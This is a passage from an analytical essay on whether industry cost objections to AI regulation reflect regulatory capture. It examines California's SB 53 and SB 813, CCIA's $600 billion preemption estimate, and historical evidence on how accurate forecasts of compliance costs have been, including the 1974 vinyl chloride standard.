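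The two men were still arguing in August 2026, when Sacks, who had left the White House, repeated his charge on a podcast. Replying on X to another speaker on that podcast, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed frontier developers and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then warned that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait in long queues for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sided with Amodei on regulation, writing that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

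### How far exemptions answer the charge

An exemption works well for the smallest developers. The developer earning $50 million in the earlier example would owe nothing instead of 40 per cent of its revenue. It would also gain an advantage, since its largest competitors would have to pay for tests that it could skip. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* explained that the bill also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A large company with a modest model would therefore escape its frontier rules.

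The burden is still uneven above the threshold. A $20 million testing bill would take 4 per cent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million, about 120 times the share it would take from one earning $60 billion. The threshold could also discourage developers just below it from growing, because one whose revenue rose from $490 million to $510 million would spend the entire increase on testing. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish information, so its cost is probably much lower. A law that required expensive tests would need lighter duties for developers that had only just crossed the threshold.

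Exemptions also do little for people who rely on open-weight models from large companies. If a rule discouraged such a company from releasing a model, start-ups that would have built on it would lose it even though they were exempt. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Whether a law does both depends on its wording, and a revenue threshold is not enough to ensure it.

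The exemption is some evidence that Anthropic did not want to exclude start-ups, since a company with that aim would have had little reason to propose sparing them. But Amodei also told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the company did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition", so it had its reputation to consider too. Legislators might have added an exemption anyway, because a legislature may protect small firms even when large ones helped to write the rule. Stigler observed that small firms usually have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily consumption, and the percentage fell as refineries grew larger.

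The charge is more plausible for some kinds of AI law than for others. Anthropic and its main American competitors had all published safety policies before SB 53, so a duty to publish one could give Anthropic only a small advantage over them. A law that made new models wait for government approval while existing ones stayed on sale could give a larger advantage. The company with the best model on the market could keep selling it while its challengers waited, and exempting small developers would not help a challenger large enough to threaten it.

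## The view that cost objections are often sound and deference is often justified

A company can have a selfish reason for calling a rule too expensive and still be right. People who take this view think both theories of capture explain why firms object, but not whether the objections are true. An official who ignores a sound objection may impose a rule that costs more than it saves. In the earlier example, removing an accident risk was worth $200 million a year and cost $100 million. If it had cost $300 million, the rule would have wasted $100 million a year.

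Some rules are certainly expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) give several examples in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI. California estimated that initial compliance with its consumer-privacy law would cost about $55 billion. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and cut the benefit consumers got from the app market by about a third. This loss to consumers appears in no company's accounts, because it falls on people who would have used the missing apps. O'Keefe and Frazier do not treat such figures as decisive, since an expensive rule may still be worth its price.

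### What firms know and regulators need

Officials often cannot foresee what a rule will cost because they do not know how the work is done. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI developers change their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, almost every week. If a law required a new two-week test after every change, developers would have to stop making weekly changes, including ones that fixed safety faults. An official who had never talked to a developer might not foresee this.

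In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg start from a similar difficulty in oil production, aviation and nuclear power. Firms in these industries tend to neglect the risks they create, because those risks are spread across many people and may lie far in the future. Yet the knowledge needed to regulate these risks often exists only inside the industry. Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg argue that a preoccupation with capture has limited scholars' understanding of expertise, which regulators and firms can produce together.

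Regulators and firms might have to work closely to design a test for biological risk. A developer may know its model thoroughly but know little about pathogens, while a government laboratory has the opposite problem. Neither could design a good test alone, so their meetings would not be a sign of capture. But this defence of close contact applies only if the regulator contributes knowledge of its own. If everything it knows comes from the firm, it is open to information capture, however cooperative the two sides are.

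### When an official cannot check the figure

An official who cannot check an industry's cost claim cannot tell whether it is honest or inflated. Suppose a test would be worth $100 million a year to the public, and the industry says it would cost $150 million. The official thinks the real cost is equally likely to be $150 million or $50 million.

If the official always defers in such cases, the public neither gains nor loses. If the official never defers, the public gains $50 million a year when the claim is false and loses $50 million when it is true, so the average gain is also zero. An official who knew the real cost would require the test only when it was cheap, for an average gain of $25 million a year. Learning the real cost is therefore worth up to $25 million a year, which would pay for many accountants and engineers.

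A penalty for exaggeration would also make claims more credible, but it might have to be very large. If the real cost is $50 million, the industry saves that much in the first year alone by persuading the official not to require the test. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, it would still gain on average unless the fine exceeded $200 million. Few courts would impose that for a wrong forecast, which a company can always say it made in good faith.

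Successfully exaggerating a test's cost also leaves little evidence, because once the official drops the test, nobody learns what it would have cost. Researchers can therefore compare forecasts with actual costs only for rules that took effect. A trial on a few models would help the regulator check the company's estimate, as would requiring the company to open its accounts to the regulator.

A company's cost claims deserve more weight when it publishes its data and workings, and when someone with no stake in the rule repeats the calculation and gets a similar answer. It also helps if the company says what would change its mind, for example by promising to accept a test once an outside laboratory offers it for $1 million. Officials can check whether a laboratory has made that offer, but they can't disprove a general statement that the test is "too expensive".

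### Conflicting laws and missing standards

In AI, trade groups often object to the cost of laws that differ from state to state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, 131 of which had become law. A company that must follow many different laws may spend heavily on lawyers and separate versions of its product without making anyone safer.

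Laws that contradict each other are worse. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said at a panel discussion that some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The objection is sound where laws conflict, but a count of bills cannot show how often they do. CCIA's analysis gives no example of two enacted AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. If laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. A single national standard need not be weak. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that ordinary preemption could then resolve direct conflicts.

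Trade groups also object to compulsory audits when there is no agreed standard to audit against. Financial auditors check a company's books against shared professional rules. Without such rules, one AI auditor might pass a model that another would fail, and the developer would pay for a report from which the public learned very little. CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups made this argument against AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditors. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

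Legislators can test an objection like this by offering to supply what is missing. As then drafted, SB 813, another California bill, would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, arguing that no seven people could know enough about fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years.

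This is a reasonable criticism of the commission. But if audits have to wait for the standards, the objection could block them for many years. A legislature could instead require audits on a few well-understood points first, such as whether a developer ran the tests it said it ran, and add others as standards appear.

### Ball's alternative to a central regulator

Ball objects more to the design of AI regulation than to its expense. He thinks a central government regulator would probably adapt too slowly, and he points to laws that use a threshold of training compute to identify the most advanced models. Many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main training run. Any fixed threshold will also eventually cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, some of which may be unable to comply.

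He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those that met a body's standards would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

This arrangement would give officials some evidence about costs. If a developer joins, they can infer that it values the legal protection more than the money it spends on certification. Staying out is harder to interpret, because the developer might find certification too expensive or might not fear lawsuits.

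When certifiers compete, the most lenient one may attract the most customers. Ball recognises this risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, such as government oversight of the certifiers. The legal protection could also leave someone injured through a customer's misuse of a certified model with no right to compensation from the developer, so victims would bear part of the scheme's cost.

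California considered a similar bargain in SB 813 and rejected it. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described an early version that gave civil immunity for harms caused by certified models. CalMatters' bill history, *SB 813* (2026), also includes a version under which courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

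The law the governor signed in September 2026 contains neither protection, nor the seven-member commission. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate independent verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This preserves victims' rights but gives developers much less reason to volunteer for an audit.

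### How CCIA reached $600 billion

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, also estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. He published his assumptions and a year-by-year table, so anyone can check his calculation.

About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He assumes that AI makes the workers who use it 15 per cent more productive and that preemption would increase adoption by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 3 per cent, or $39 billion of the $1.3 trillion.

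The other $561 billion, or about 93 per cent of the total, is extra tax revenue. For this, Wagener used a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimated that AI would make the American economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035. Wagener spread this gain evenly over ten years, which adds about $3.24 trillion of output in all. The federal government usually collects 17.3 per cent of national output in tax, so

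$3,244 billion × 0.173 = $561 billion

The 1.5 per cent is Arnon's estimate of the difference between an economy with generative AI and one without it. Wagener mistakenly attributed the whole difference to preemption. His figure is right only if state laws would otherwise prevent everything AI could add to the economy by 2035. Even CCIA says only that adoption would "likely slow significantly" without preemption.

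The table shows how the total changes if state laws would destroy only part of AI's contribution, leaving the procurement figure as it is.

| Share of AI's gain lost to state laws (per cent) | Extra tax revenue from preemption ($ billion) | Total saving ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 561 | 600 |
| 20 | 112 | 151 |
| 5 | 28 | 67 |

CCIA offers no evidence for any of these percentages. The middle row most resembles its own assumption about contractors, and it gives a quarter of the published total. In what he calls a very preliminary analysis, Arnon estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Deficits and tax revenue are different measures, but it is odd for one AI law to save the government more than AI as a whole.

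Wagener called his $600 billion estimate conservative because he had used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, but that choice does not make the estimate cautious about the effect of preemption. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. The figure more than doubled because Wagener changed his assumptions about productivity and growth. Neither version measured what any state law had cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) pointed out that the $600 billion figure was not an independent estimate.

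State laws may still be expensive. Even the last row of the table is a large sum, though a full accounting would also have to subtract the value of any harm those laws prevent. The error is easy to find because CCIA showed its calculations, but an official who had seen only the headline figure could not have detected it.

### Duties that wait for cheaper compliance

O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a way to take cost objections seriously without abandoning a rule. They expect AI to take over much of the compliance work, such as running safety tests, monitoring for incidents and filing reports. A legislature could therefore pass a safety law now that takes effect only when software can do most of this work cheaply, a condition they call an automatability trigger. The two say they generally disagree with each other about how much to regulate AI.

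Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of any model that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Checking a model for this now takes a lot of work by human experts, which a large company can afford but a small one may not. Under the trigger, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless models and miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones. It would also have to be available to every company covered by the law for $10,000 or less per model.

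The trigger limits how much each firm pays for the test, whereas a revenue threshold only decides which firms pay. It also turns a vague complaint about cost into a condition that officials can check. But it does not help with compulsory waiting periods, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge software cannot shorten, and a market leader may mind delay most.

They also concede that a trigger could bring a law into force too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the software that tests for them. The sample conditions show how that might happen. A test that misses 1 per cent of dangerous models has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 300 in a row, so officials would need to see a test succeed on about 300 dangerous models to be 95 per cent confident that it met the standard. That many are unlikely to exist, and nobody should want to create them for testing.

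A developer that opposed the law could use this uncertainty to delay it by disputing the error rates or refusing to let outsiders try the test on its models. A software company would have good reason to build the test, because the law would bring it customers, but it would need the developers' cooperation to prove that the test worked. A Secretary of Commerce who disliked the law could also put off the decision indefinitely.

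Legislators could limit the delay by having the law take effect when the software is ready or after two years, whichever comes first. Developers would then gain nothing by stalling beyond two years. Legislators could also apply the law immediately to the largest developers, which can already afford to hire the experts, and let only smaller ones wait for the cheap test.

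## How accurate forecasts of compliance cost have been

An official who cannot check a new cost claim can look at how accurate earlier ones were by comparing a rule's ex ante cost, forecast before it takes effect, with its ex post cost, measured afterwards. Few people have made this comparison, partly because agencies have no general duty to check their own forecasts and may embarrass themselves if they do. Most of the comparisons concern American environmental and workplace rules, and nearly all test forecasts by government agencies, so they are only indirect evidence on whether firms exaggerate.

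### Forecasts by government agencies

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with outcomes for 28 rules. The agencies' forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, the forecast was about right or there was too little evidence to judge.

An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), gives separate results for each of 25 rules. Eighteen were American federal rules, four came from California and three from other countries. The three economists found them by searching the literature and consulting more than 50 experts. They kept a rule only if an experienced agency had forecast its cost and someone had later studied the outcome in some detail. Some experts were sure that particular forecasts had been badly wrong, but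 the economists found no detailed evidence for several of those rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within 25 per cent of it, or within the agency's own margin of error.

| What the agency forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

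The total cost of compliance can come in below the forecast because firms remove less pollution than expected. Suppose an agency expects firms to remove 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant at $100 a tonne, for a total of $100,000. If they remove only 500 tonnes at $120 a tonne, they spend $60,000. The forecast total was much too high, even though each tonne cost more than predicted and the public got half the expected benefit.

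A government contractor expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million to comply with a 1976 rule on emissions from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. The firms spent between $5 million and $7 million, and a major reason was that they had not fully complied. Of the 12 rules whose total cost was lower than forecast, Harrington and colleagues marked four where compliance differed substantially from what the agency had planned.

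Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of cost per unit were too high for six of the 18 federal rules they listed, too low for six and about right for six. The overall tendency to overestimate came from California and abroad, where six of seven forecasts were too high. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits or road charges, and agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those. Incentive-based rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation, so Harrington and colleagues worried that they had accidentally picked rules prone to overestimation.

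The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) examined eight rules, all from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Office, which advised Congress, used published case studies for three rules and commissioned new research on the other five. It chose three of those five because they were controversial and prominent, and picked the other two more or less at random from recent safety standards. Each row of the table uses a single year's prices.

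| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 (plastics makers) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978 (textile makers) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978 (smelters that recycle lead) | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by early 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | Modestly higher |
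| Formaldehyde, 1987 (metal foundries) | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year |
| Grain dust, 1987 (elevators and mills) | $41–69 million a year | Too little data |
| Power presses, 1988 (manufacturers) | $49–77 million a year | Hardly any firm took part |
| Powered platforms, 1989 (high-rise buildings) | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | From a saving of $0.6 million to a cost of $0.4 million |

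Forecast costs were too high for four of the eight rules and too low for two, and the other two forecasts can't be compared with actual costs. The lead rule belongs in the same group as the coke oven rule, because smelters mostly gave workers respirators and better washing facilities instead of cleaning the air. In 1994, most plants still exceeded even the older, looser limit on lead in the air. These results can't be added to the earlier count because six of the eight rules appear in both studies.

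Later work has found less overestimation. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reported nine new case studies containing 34 comparisons, and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, ten of the 22 benefit forecasts were at least 25 per cent too high, six were relatively accurate and six were too low. An official who lowered the forecast cost of a rule, but not its forecast benefit, could therefore make the rule look better than it was.

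Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Most of the studies examined how firms had complied, but only some gave evidence on particular components of per-unit cost. Even for major rules, researchers often don't know exactly what firms paid to comply.

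Counting overestimates can also mislead. Suppose an agency forecasts that five rules will cost $100 million each. Four cost $70 million each and the fifth costs $220 million. Four of the five forecasts were too high, and the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.23, which looks like a bias, but the total cost is exactly the $500 million the agency predicted. This probably does not explain the 1999 result, because the overestimates there were more common among the larger rules, and both underestimates of total cost were for comparatively small ones.

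### Forecasts by firms

Harrington and colleagues left industry forecasts out of their count because firms might overstate costs on purpose. They describe a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared forecasts of investment in pollution control with what sectors later reported spending. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 per cent too low to 156 per cent too high. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The comparison is rough because the data covered entire sectors rather than individual rules.

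In 1994 California's air regulator expected technology for low-emission vehicles to add $114 to the cost of a car, while an industry estimate put it at $788. The regulator's 1998 survey found an actual cost of $83. On those figures, the industry estimate was more than nine times the actual cost, and the regulator's was about 40 per cent too high. But the regulator was checking its own forecast, and studies of these cars differed widely over whether to include indirect costs, so some of the gap between the estimates may reflect differences in which costs each side counted.

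Critics of industry can also exaggerate how wrong its forecasts were. Before Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, some industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150, and people often cited the difference as proof of a tenfold overestimate. The economist Dallas Burtraw thought the fair comparison was between a forecast permit price of $250 and an actual price of about $125, which is a twofold overestimate.

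Firms' forecasts have been less accurate when they predicted disaster. In six of the eight rulemakings that the Office of Technology Assessment studied, industry representatives argued that compliance would be unworkable, for instance because the technology did not exist or many plants would close. In five of the six, the industries complied without great difficulty, and very few companies left the business because of the rule. The exception was lead, whose price collapsed just as smelters faced new rules from two agencies.

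### The vinyl chloride standard of 1974

Manufacturers turn vinyl chloride, a gas, into PVC, the plastic used for water pipes and flooring. By early 1975, 13 workers in the industry had died of a rare liver cancer. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the industry had received new findings from rat studies in confidence and did not share them for six months with the federal institute that studies workplace hazards. Keeping officials from seeing evidence they need in order to act is the simplest form of information capture.

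In April 1974 the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, set an emergency limit of 50 parts per million in workplace air. Four days later a laboratory reported the same cancer in mice exposed to that level. OSHA then proposed a limit of "no detectable level".

*OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection published by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group, includes a statement by the Society of the Plastics Industry that none of its members could operate under the standard federal researchers had recommended. The project also records Hooker Chemical's testimony in July that it could not meet the proposed limit and keep its plants running, and its prediction that at least 50,000 jobs would be lost. Goodyear warned that if it had to stop making PVC resin, it would lose 2,000 jobs and its customers would lose many times that number.

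Goodyear's figure shows how many jobs depended on the product, but not whether the rule would end production, which was the point in dispute. CCIA's $600 billion estimate for preemption has the same weakness.

Some of the pessimism was probably sincere. According to notes of a May 1974 meeting of the Vinyl Chloride Safety Association (1974), Conoco could meet an average of 10 ppm at one plant and 25 ppm at another, Diamond Shamrock found 25 ppm acceptable, and Firestone planned to say that it could not operate at zero. An engineer who thought 10 ppm was the best a plant could do would honestly have called a much lower limit impossible.

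OSHA's final rule on vinyl chloride, issued in October 1974, was a little looser than its proposal. It limited exposure to 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The old permanent standard had allowed 500 ppm. OSHA published no cost estimate, but its technical consultant, who thought 1 ppm infeasible, produced the most credible forecast, about $1 billion. The industry sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the standard in January 1975 and rejected the claim that it was technologically infeasible, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975).

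The vinyl chloride rule allowed firms up to seven years to install the necessary equipment, but they complied within about 18 months. A survey of the industry put their spending at $228 million to $278 million, roughly a quarter of the forecast. The Office of Technology Assessment found that costs rose and production capacity fell, but only modestly, with little sign of financial strain. American and Canadian plants were making about 15 billion pounds of PVC a year by 2002, according to *Vinyl Chloride*, a critical history of the chemical's regulation.

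Nobody had foreseen "stripping", a process that removes leftover vinyl chloride from newly made resin so that less of it escapes later. It reached the market within a year of the rule and improved both production and safety. Other new processes largely ended the need for workers to climb into the reactors and clean them by hand, which had been one of the main sources of heavy exposure. Some companies earned money by licensing their inventions to competitors.

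Stripping probably does not explain the whole gap. Most of what firms did, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating equipment, was on OSHA's list before the rule took effect. The consultant must also have overestimated the cost or extent of some of these ordinary measures. The consultant and the industry both submitted their estimates after the public hearings, so outsiders had little chance to find the mistakes.

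The government's consultant made the fourfold error. The industry was further off, since it had mostly predicted closure, although many of its statements were about a limit of zero rather than the 1 ppm that OSHA adopted.

### Why forecasts are wrong

Innovation is the usual explanation for overestimates. In 1986 nobody could produce the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially, so forecasters left it out when they estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. By the early 1990s most new American cars used it in their air conditioning. Forecasters also underestimated the scrubbers used in power stations, expecting them to remove 80 to 85 per cent of the sulphur dioxide when they typically removed about 95 per cent.

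When a rule costs less than firms predicted, they did not necessarily exaggerate. If firms protest and officials postpone the rule for two years, engineers may use that time to find a cheaper method. The original forecast then looks far too high, although it might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect at once. Postponement does not always lower costs, however. An EPA programme for inspecting vehicle emissions started years late and still cost more per unit of pollution removed than the agency had predicted.

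A forecast can overstate the cost of compliance even when a cheaper method is already available. OSHA assumed that foundries would meet the formaldehyde limit by adding ventilation and enclosing their equipment. Most of them instead switched to resins containing less formaldehyde, which were already on sale and which OSHA had identified. OSHA based its estimate on the more expensive method because it expected to defend the rule in court, where it would have to show that firms could comply using proven technology. An estimate made for that purpose is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

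Firms can strategically exaggerate what a rule would cost them, and agencies rely on firms for much of their data, so the exaggeration can end up in an official forecast. Firms can also overestimate costs without meaning to. A firm that has to say what a proposed rule would cost will often quote the price of equipment it can buy today, because working out the cheapest solution takes engineers' time that would be wasted if the rule never passed.

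Even random errors can bias cost forecasts upward, because the affected firms have a strong reason to complain about an estimate that is too low and no reason to mention one that is too high. Harrington and colleagues suspect that OSHA's error about the resins would have come to light before the rule was final if it had made the forecast too low.

Officials also soften rules late in the process and do not always update the cost estimate. A 1997 study of 12 rules found that all of them changed during drafting in ways that saved money. When an agency forecasts the cost of a strict draft and then issues a milder rule, the low final cost does not mean that the strict version would have been cheap.

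Harrington and colleagues found no sign that the EPA or OSHA systematically understated costs, contrary to a rival theory that agencies do so because they want to regulate. They contrast this with public works, where officials often underestimate costs, sometimes deliberately. The difference may be that regulated firms object to low estimates because they have to pay the excess, whereas a contractor gains when a stadium or railway goes over budget.

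### Rules that cost more than forecast

When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb in 1988, it estimated the cost at $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use but overestimated how well those substitutes would work. Potatoes accounted for only about 15 per cent of aldicarb use, yet a virus that spread through the potato crop may have cost more than $100 million by itself. The agency later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

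A rule requiring an extra brake light high on the back of American cars cost about twice the forecast. Harrington and colleagues mention the rule but left it out of their count because it was neither environmental nor occupational. In Ontario, monitoring industrial waste water cost C$50.9 million against a forecast of C$43.6 million. That forecast counts as accurate, but the errors for particular industries were far larger. Electricity producers paid almost twice what the government had predicted, while the forecast for metal mines was more than three times the actual cost.

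OSHA's 1988 rule on power presses, which stamp metal parts, let firms use electronic sensors to start the machines if an independent organisation certified the equipment. OSHA expected productivity gains of about $182 million a year, far more than the cost of taking part. But almost nobody had considered the potential cost of lawsuits after an accident, and the rule failed because no outside organisation found certification worth that risk. A law that requires third-party audits of AI models could have the same problem if auditors were liable for accidents they failed to prevent.

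Most retrospective studies measure only direct spending. They seldom include managers' time, disrupted production or products that firms never developed, so a rule can appear to have cost less than forecast when it actually cost more. Harrington and colleagues cite two economy-wide models in which the long-run cost of regulation was 30 to 50 per cent higher than direct spending, though they doubt that anyone can test such models against real outcomes.

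### The repealed brake rule for oil trains

In 2015 the US Department of Transportation required electronically controlled brakes on certain trains carrying crude oil and other flammable liquids. Ordinary train brakes respond to a change in air pressure, which takes time to travel from car to car, while an electronic signal reaches every car almost at once. Railways objected that the brakes would cost too much and add little safety. Congress ordered a new review, and in 2018 the department repealed the requirement after estimating in a revised analysis that the costs exceeded the benefits.

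Reporters then found that the new analysis had left out some of the damage the brakes would have prevented. The department acknowledged the omission but said correcting it would not have changed the decision. The dispute was therefore partly about benefits, so a better forecast of the brakes' cost would not have settled it.

The department repealed the rule before the deadline for fitting the brakes, so nobody can compare the forecast with what railways would have paid. Rules like this one are missing from every count above, whether firms defeated them by exaggerating the cost or officials dropped them because they really were too expensive.

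### How to use the record when judging a new claim

A federal agency's forecast of cost per unit should not be lowered automatically, because past forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low. A firm's own forecast probably should be lowered, but there is too little evidence to say by how much. The vinyl chloride case does not justify dividing every industry forecast by four, particularly because the forecast in that case did not come from the industry.

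Officials can work out how wrong a cost estimate would have to be to change their decision. Suppose a developer says that a safety test would cost $40 million a year, and officials value the benefit at $25 million. The test is worth requiring if the developer has overestimated the cost by a factor of more than 40 ÷ 25, or 1.6. The forecasts for formaldehyde, cotton dust and vinyl chloride were all further off than that, so officials should investigate before accepting the objection. If the benefit were only $5 million, the developer would have to be wrong by a factor of eight. Errors that large are rare except where firms failed to comply, so the objection would probably be sound.

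How a rule is written also affects how far its cost is likely to fall. The plastics makers and foundries could choose how to meet their limits, so they were able to find cheaper methods. AI developers would have similar freedom under a law that required them to show that a model lacked some dangerous ability, but much less under one that prescribed a particular test or a fixed waiting period before release. None of these studies covers AI, and they rarely measure delay or lost innovation, the costs that AI companies stress most. Past experience is therefore more useful for judging a developer's estimate of the staff and computing costs of testing than its estimate of what it would lose by waiting.

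## Whether concentrated industries get more of what they ask for

Studies that compare forecast and actual costs leave out the rules that firms defeated, so they can't show how often firms win. Other researchers have measured lobbying and what followed it. An industry with few firms might spend more on lobbying, be more united in what it lobbies for, or get more of what it wants. Any of these can happen without the others, though critics of big business often treat them as the same thing. The evidence is strongest on spending and weakest on results.

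### Lobbying after mergers

A merger makes an industry more concentrated on a known date, so researchers can compare lobbying before and after it. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, did this for American public companies from 1999 to 2017. For each half-year, they added together the lobbying of companies that would eventually merge, even before the merger took place. Otherwise lobbying would seem to jump at each merger only because the buyer had absorbed another company's lobbyists.

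After an average merger, the combined company spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on federal lobbying every half-year, an increase of about 15 to 35 per cent. The increase was larger when the merging companies were big or came from the same industry. Trade associations in the industry also spent about $150,000 to $210,000 more per half-year. Campaign contributions rose too, but not reliably.

Olson would have expected this, because fewer firms means less free riding. Cowgill and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their model, firms make a product for $1 a unit and sell it at a price of A + R − Q, where A reflects the size of the market, Q is total output and R is the amount that a favourable policy adds to the price. An official who would otherwise choose R = 0 accepts a higher R in return for lobbying worth wR² ÷ 2, where w measures how much the official dislikes departing from the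 best policy. The official then chooses

two competing firms: R = 4(A − 1) ÷ (9w − 4)

one merged firm: R = (A − 1) ÷ (2w − 1)

If A is 11 and w is 2, a merger raises R from $2.86 to $3.33 and total lobbying by 36 per cent. Two competing firms respond to a favourable policy by producing more, which passes part of the gain to their customers. A merged firm keeps more of the gain, so it will pay more for the policy.

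The model covers protections such as import taxes, which shield an industry from outside competitors. The same reasoning applies to firms that want relief from a costly safety rule, because cutting $3 from the cost of each unit raises profit exactly as much as adding $3 to the price. The reasoning does not apply when a rule divides the industry. If a market leader lobbies for a rule and its challenger lobbies against it, a merger between them ends the contest and may reduce lobbying.

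The main threat to the result is that companies choose when to merge. Cheap foreign competition, for example, might lead companies to merge and also to ask the government for help. Cowgill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with controls for anything that affected a whole industry in a given half-year, and got similar results. They also found little sign that companies had increased their lobbying in the six months before a merger to get it approved.

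In a separate test, they predicted each company's mergers from waves of mergers in its industries rather than from its own decisions. This produced the higher estimates. But new regulations and technologies can set off merger waves and might also cause companies to lobby more, so the test does not remove the problem entirely. The three economists call their results "far from conclusive". They also note that Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani, who compared whole industries, found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry was and how concentrated its lobbying was.

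### Whether lobbying makes firms bigger

Company size and lobbying might be linked because large companies lobby more or because lobbying helps companies grow. Huneeus and Kim (2018), in *The Effects of Firms’ Lobbying on Resource Misallocation*, tried to measure the effect of lobbying on company size using assignments to congressional committees. When a politician from a district near a company's headquarters joins an important committee, the company's connections become more valuable without any decision on its part. They estimated that a 10 per cent increase in lobbying led to a 3 per cent increase in revenue.

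For a company with $1 billion in revenue and a lobbying budget of $1 million, that would mean $30 million more revenue for an extra $100,000 spent on lobbying. Revenue is not profit, but this is still a suspiciously good return, given that 84 per cent of the units in the merger data never lobbied. The estimate would be too high if politicians on powerful committees helped local companies whether or not those companies lobbied.

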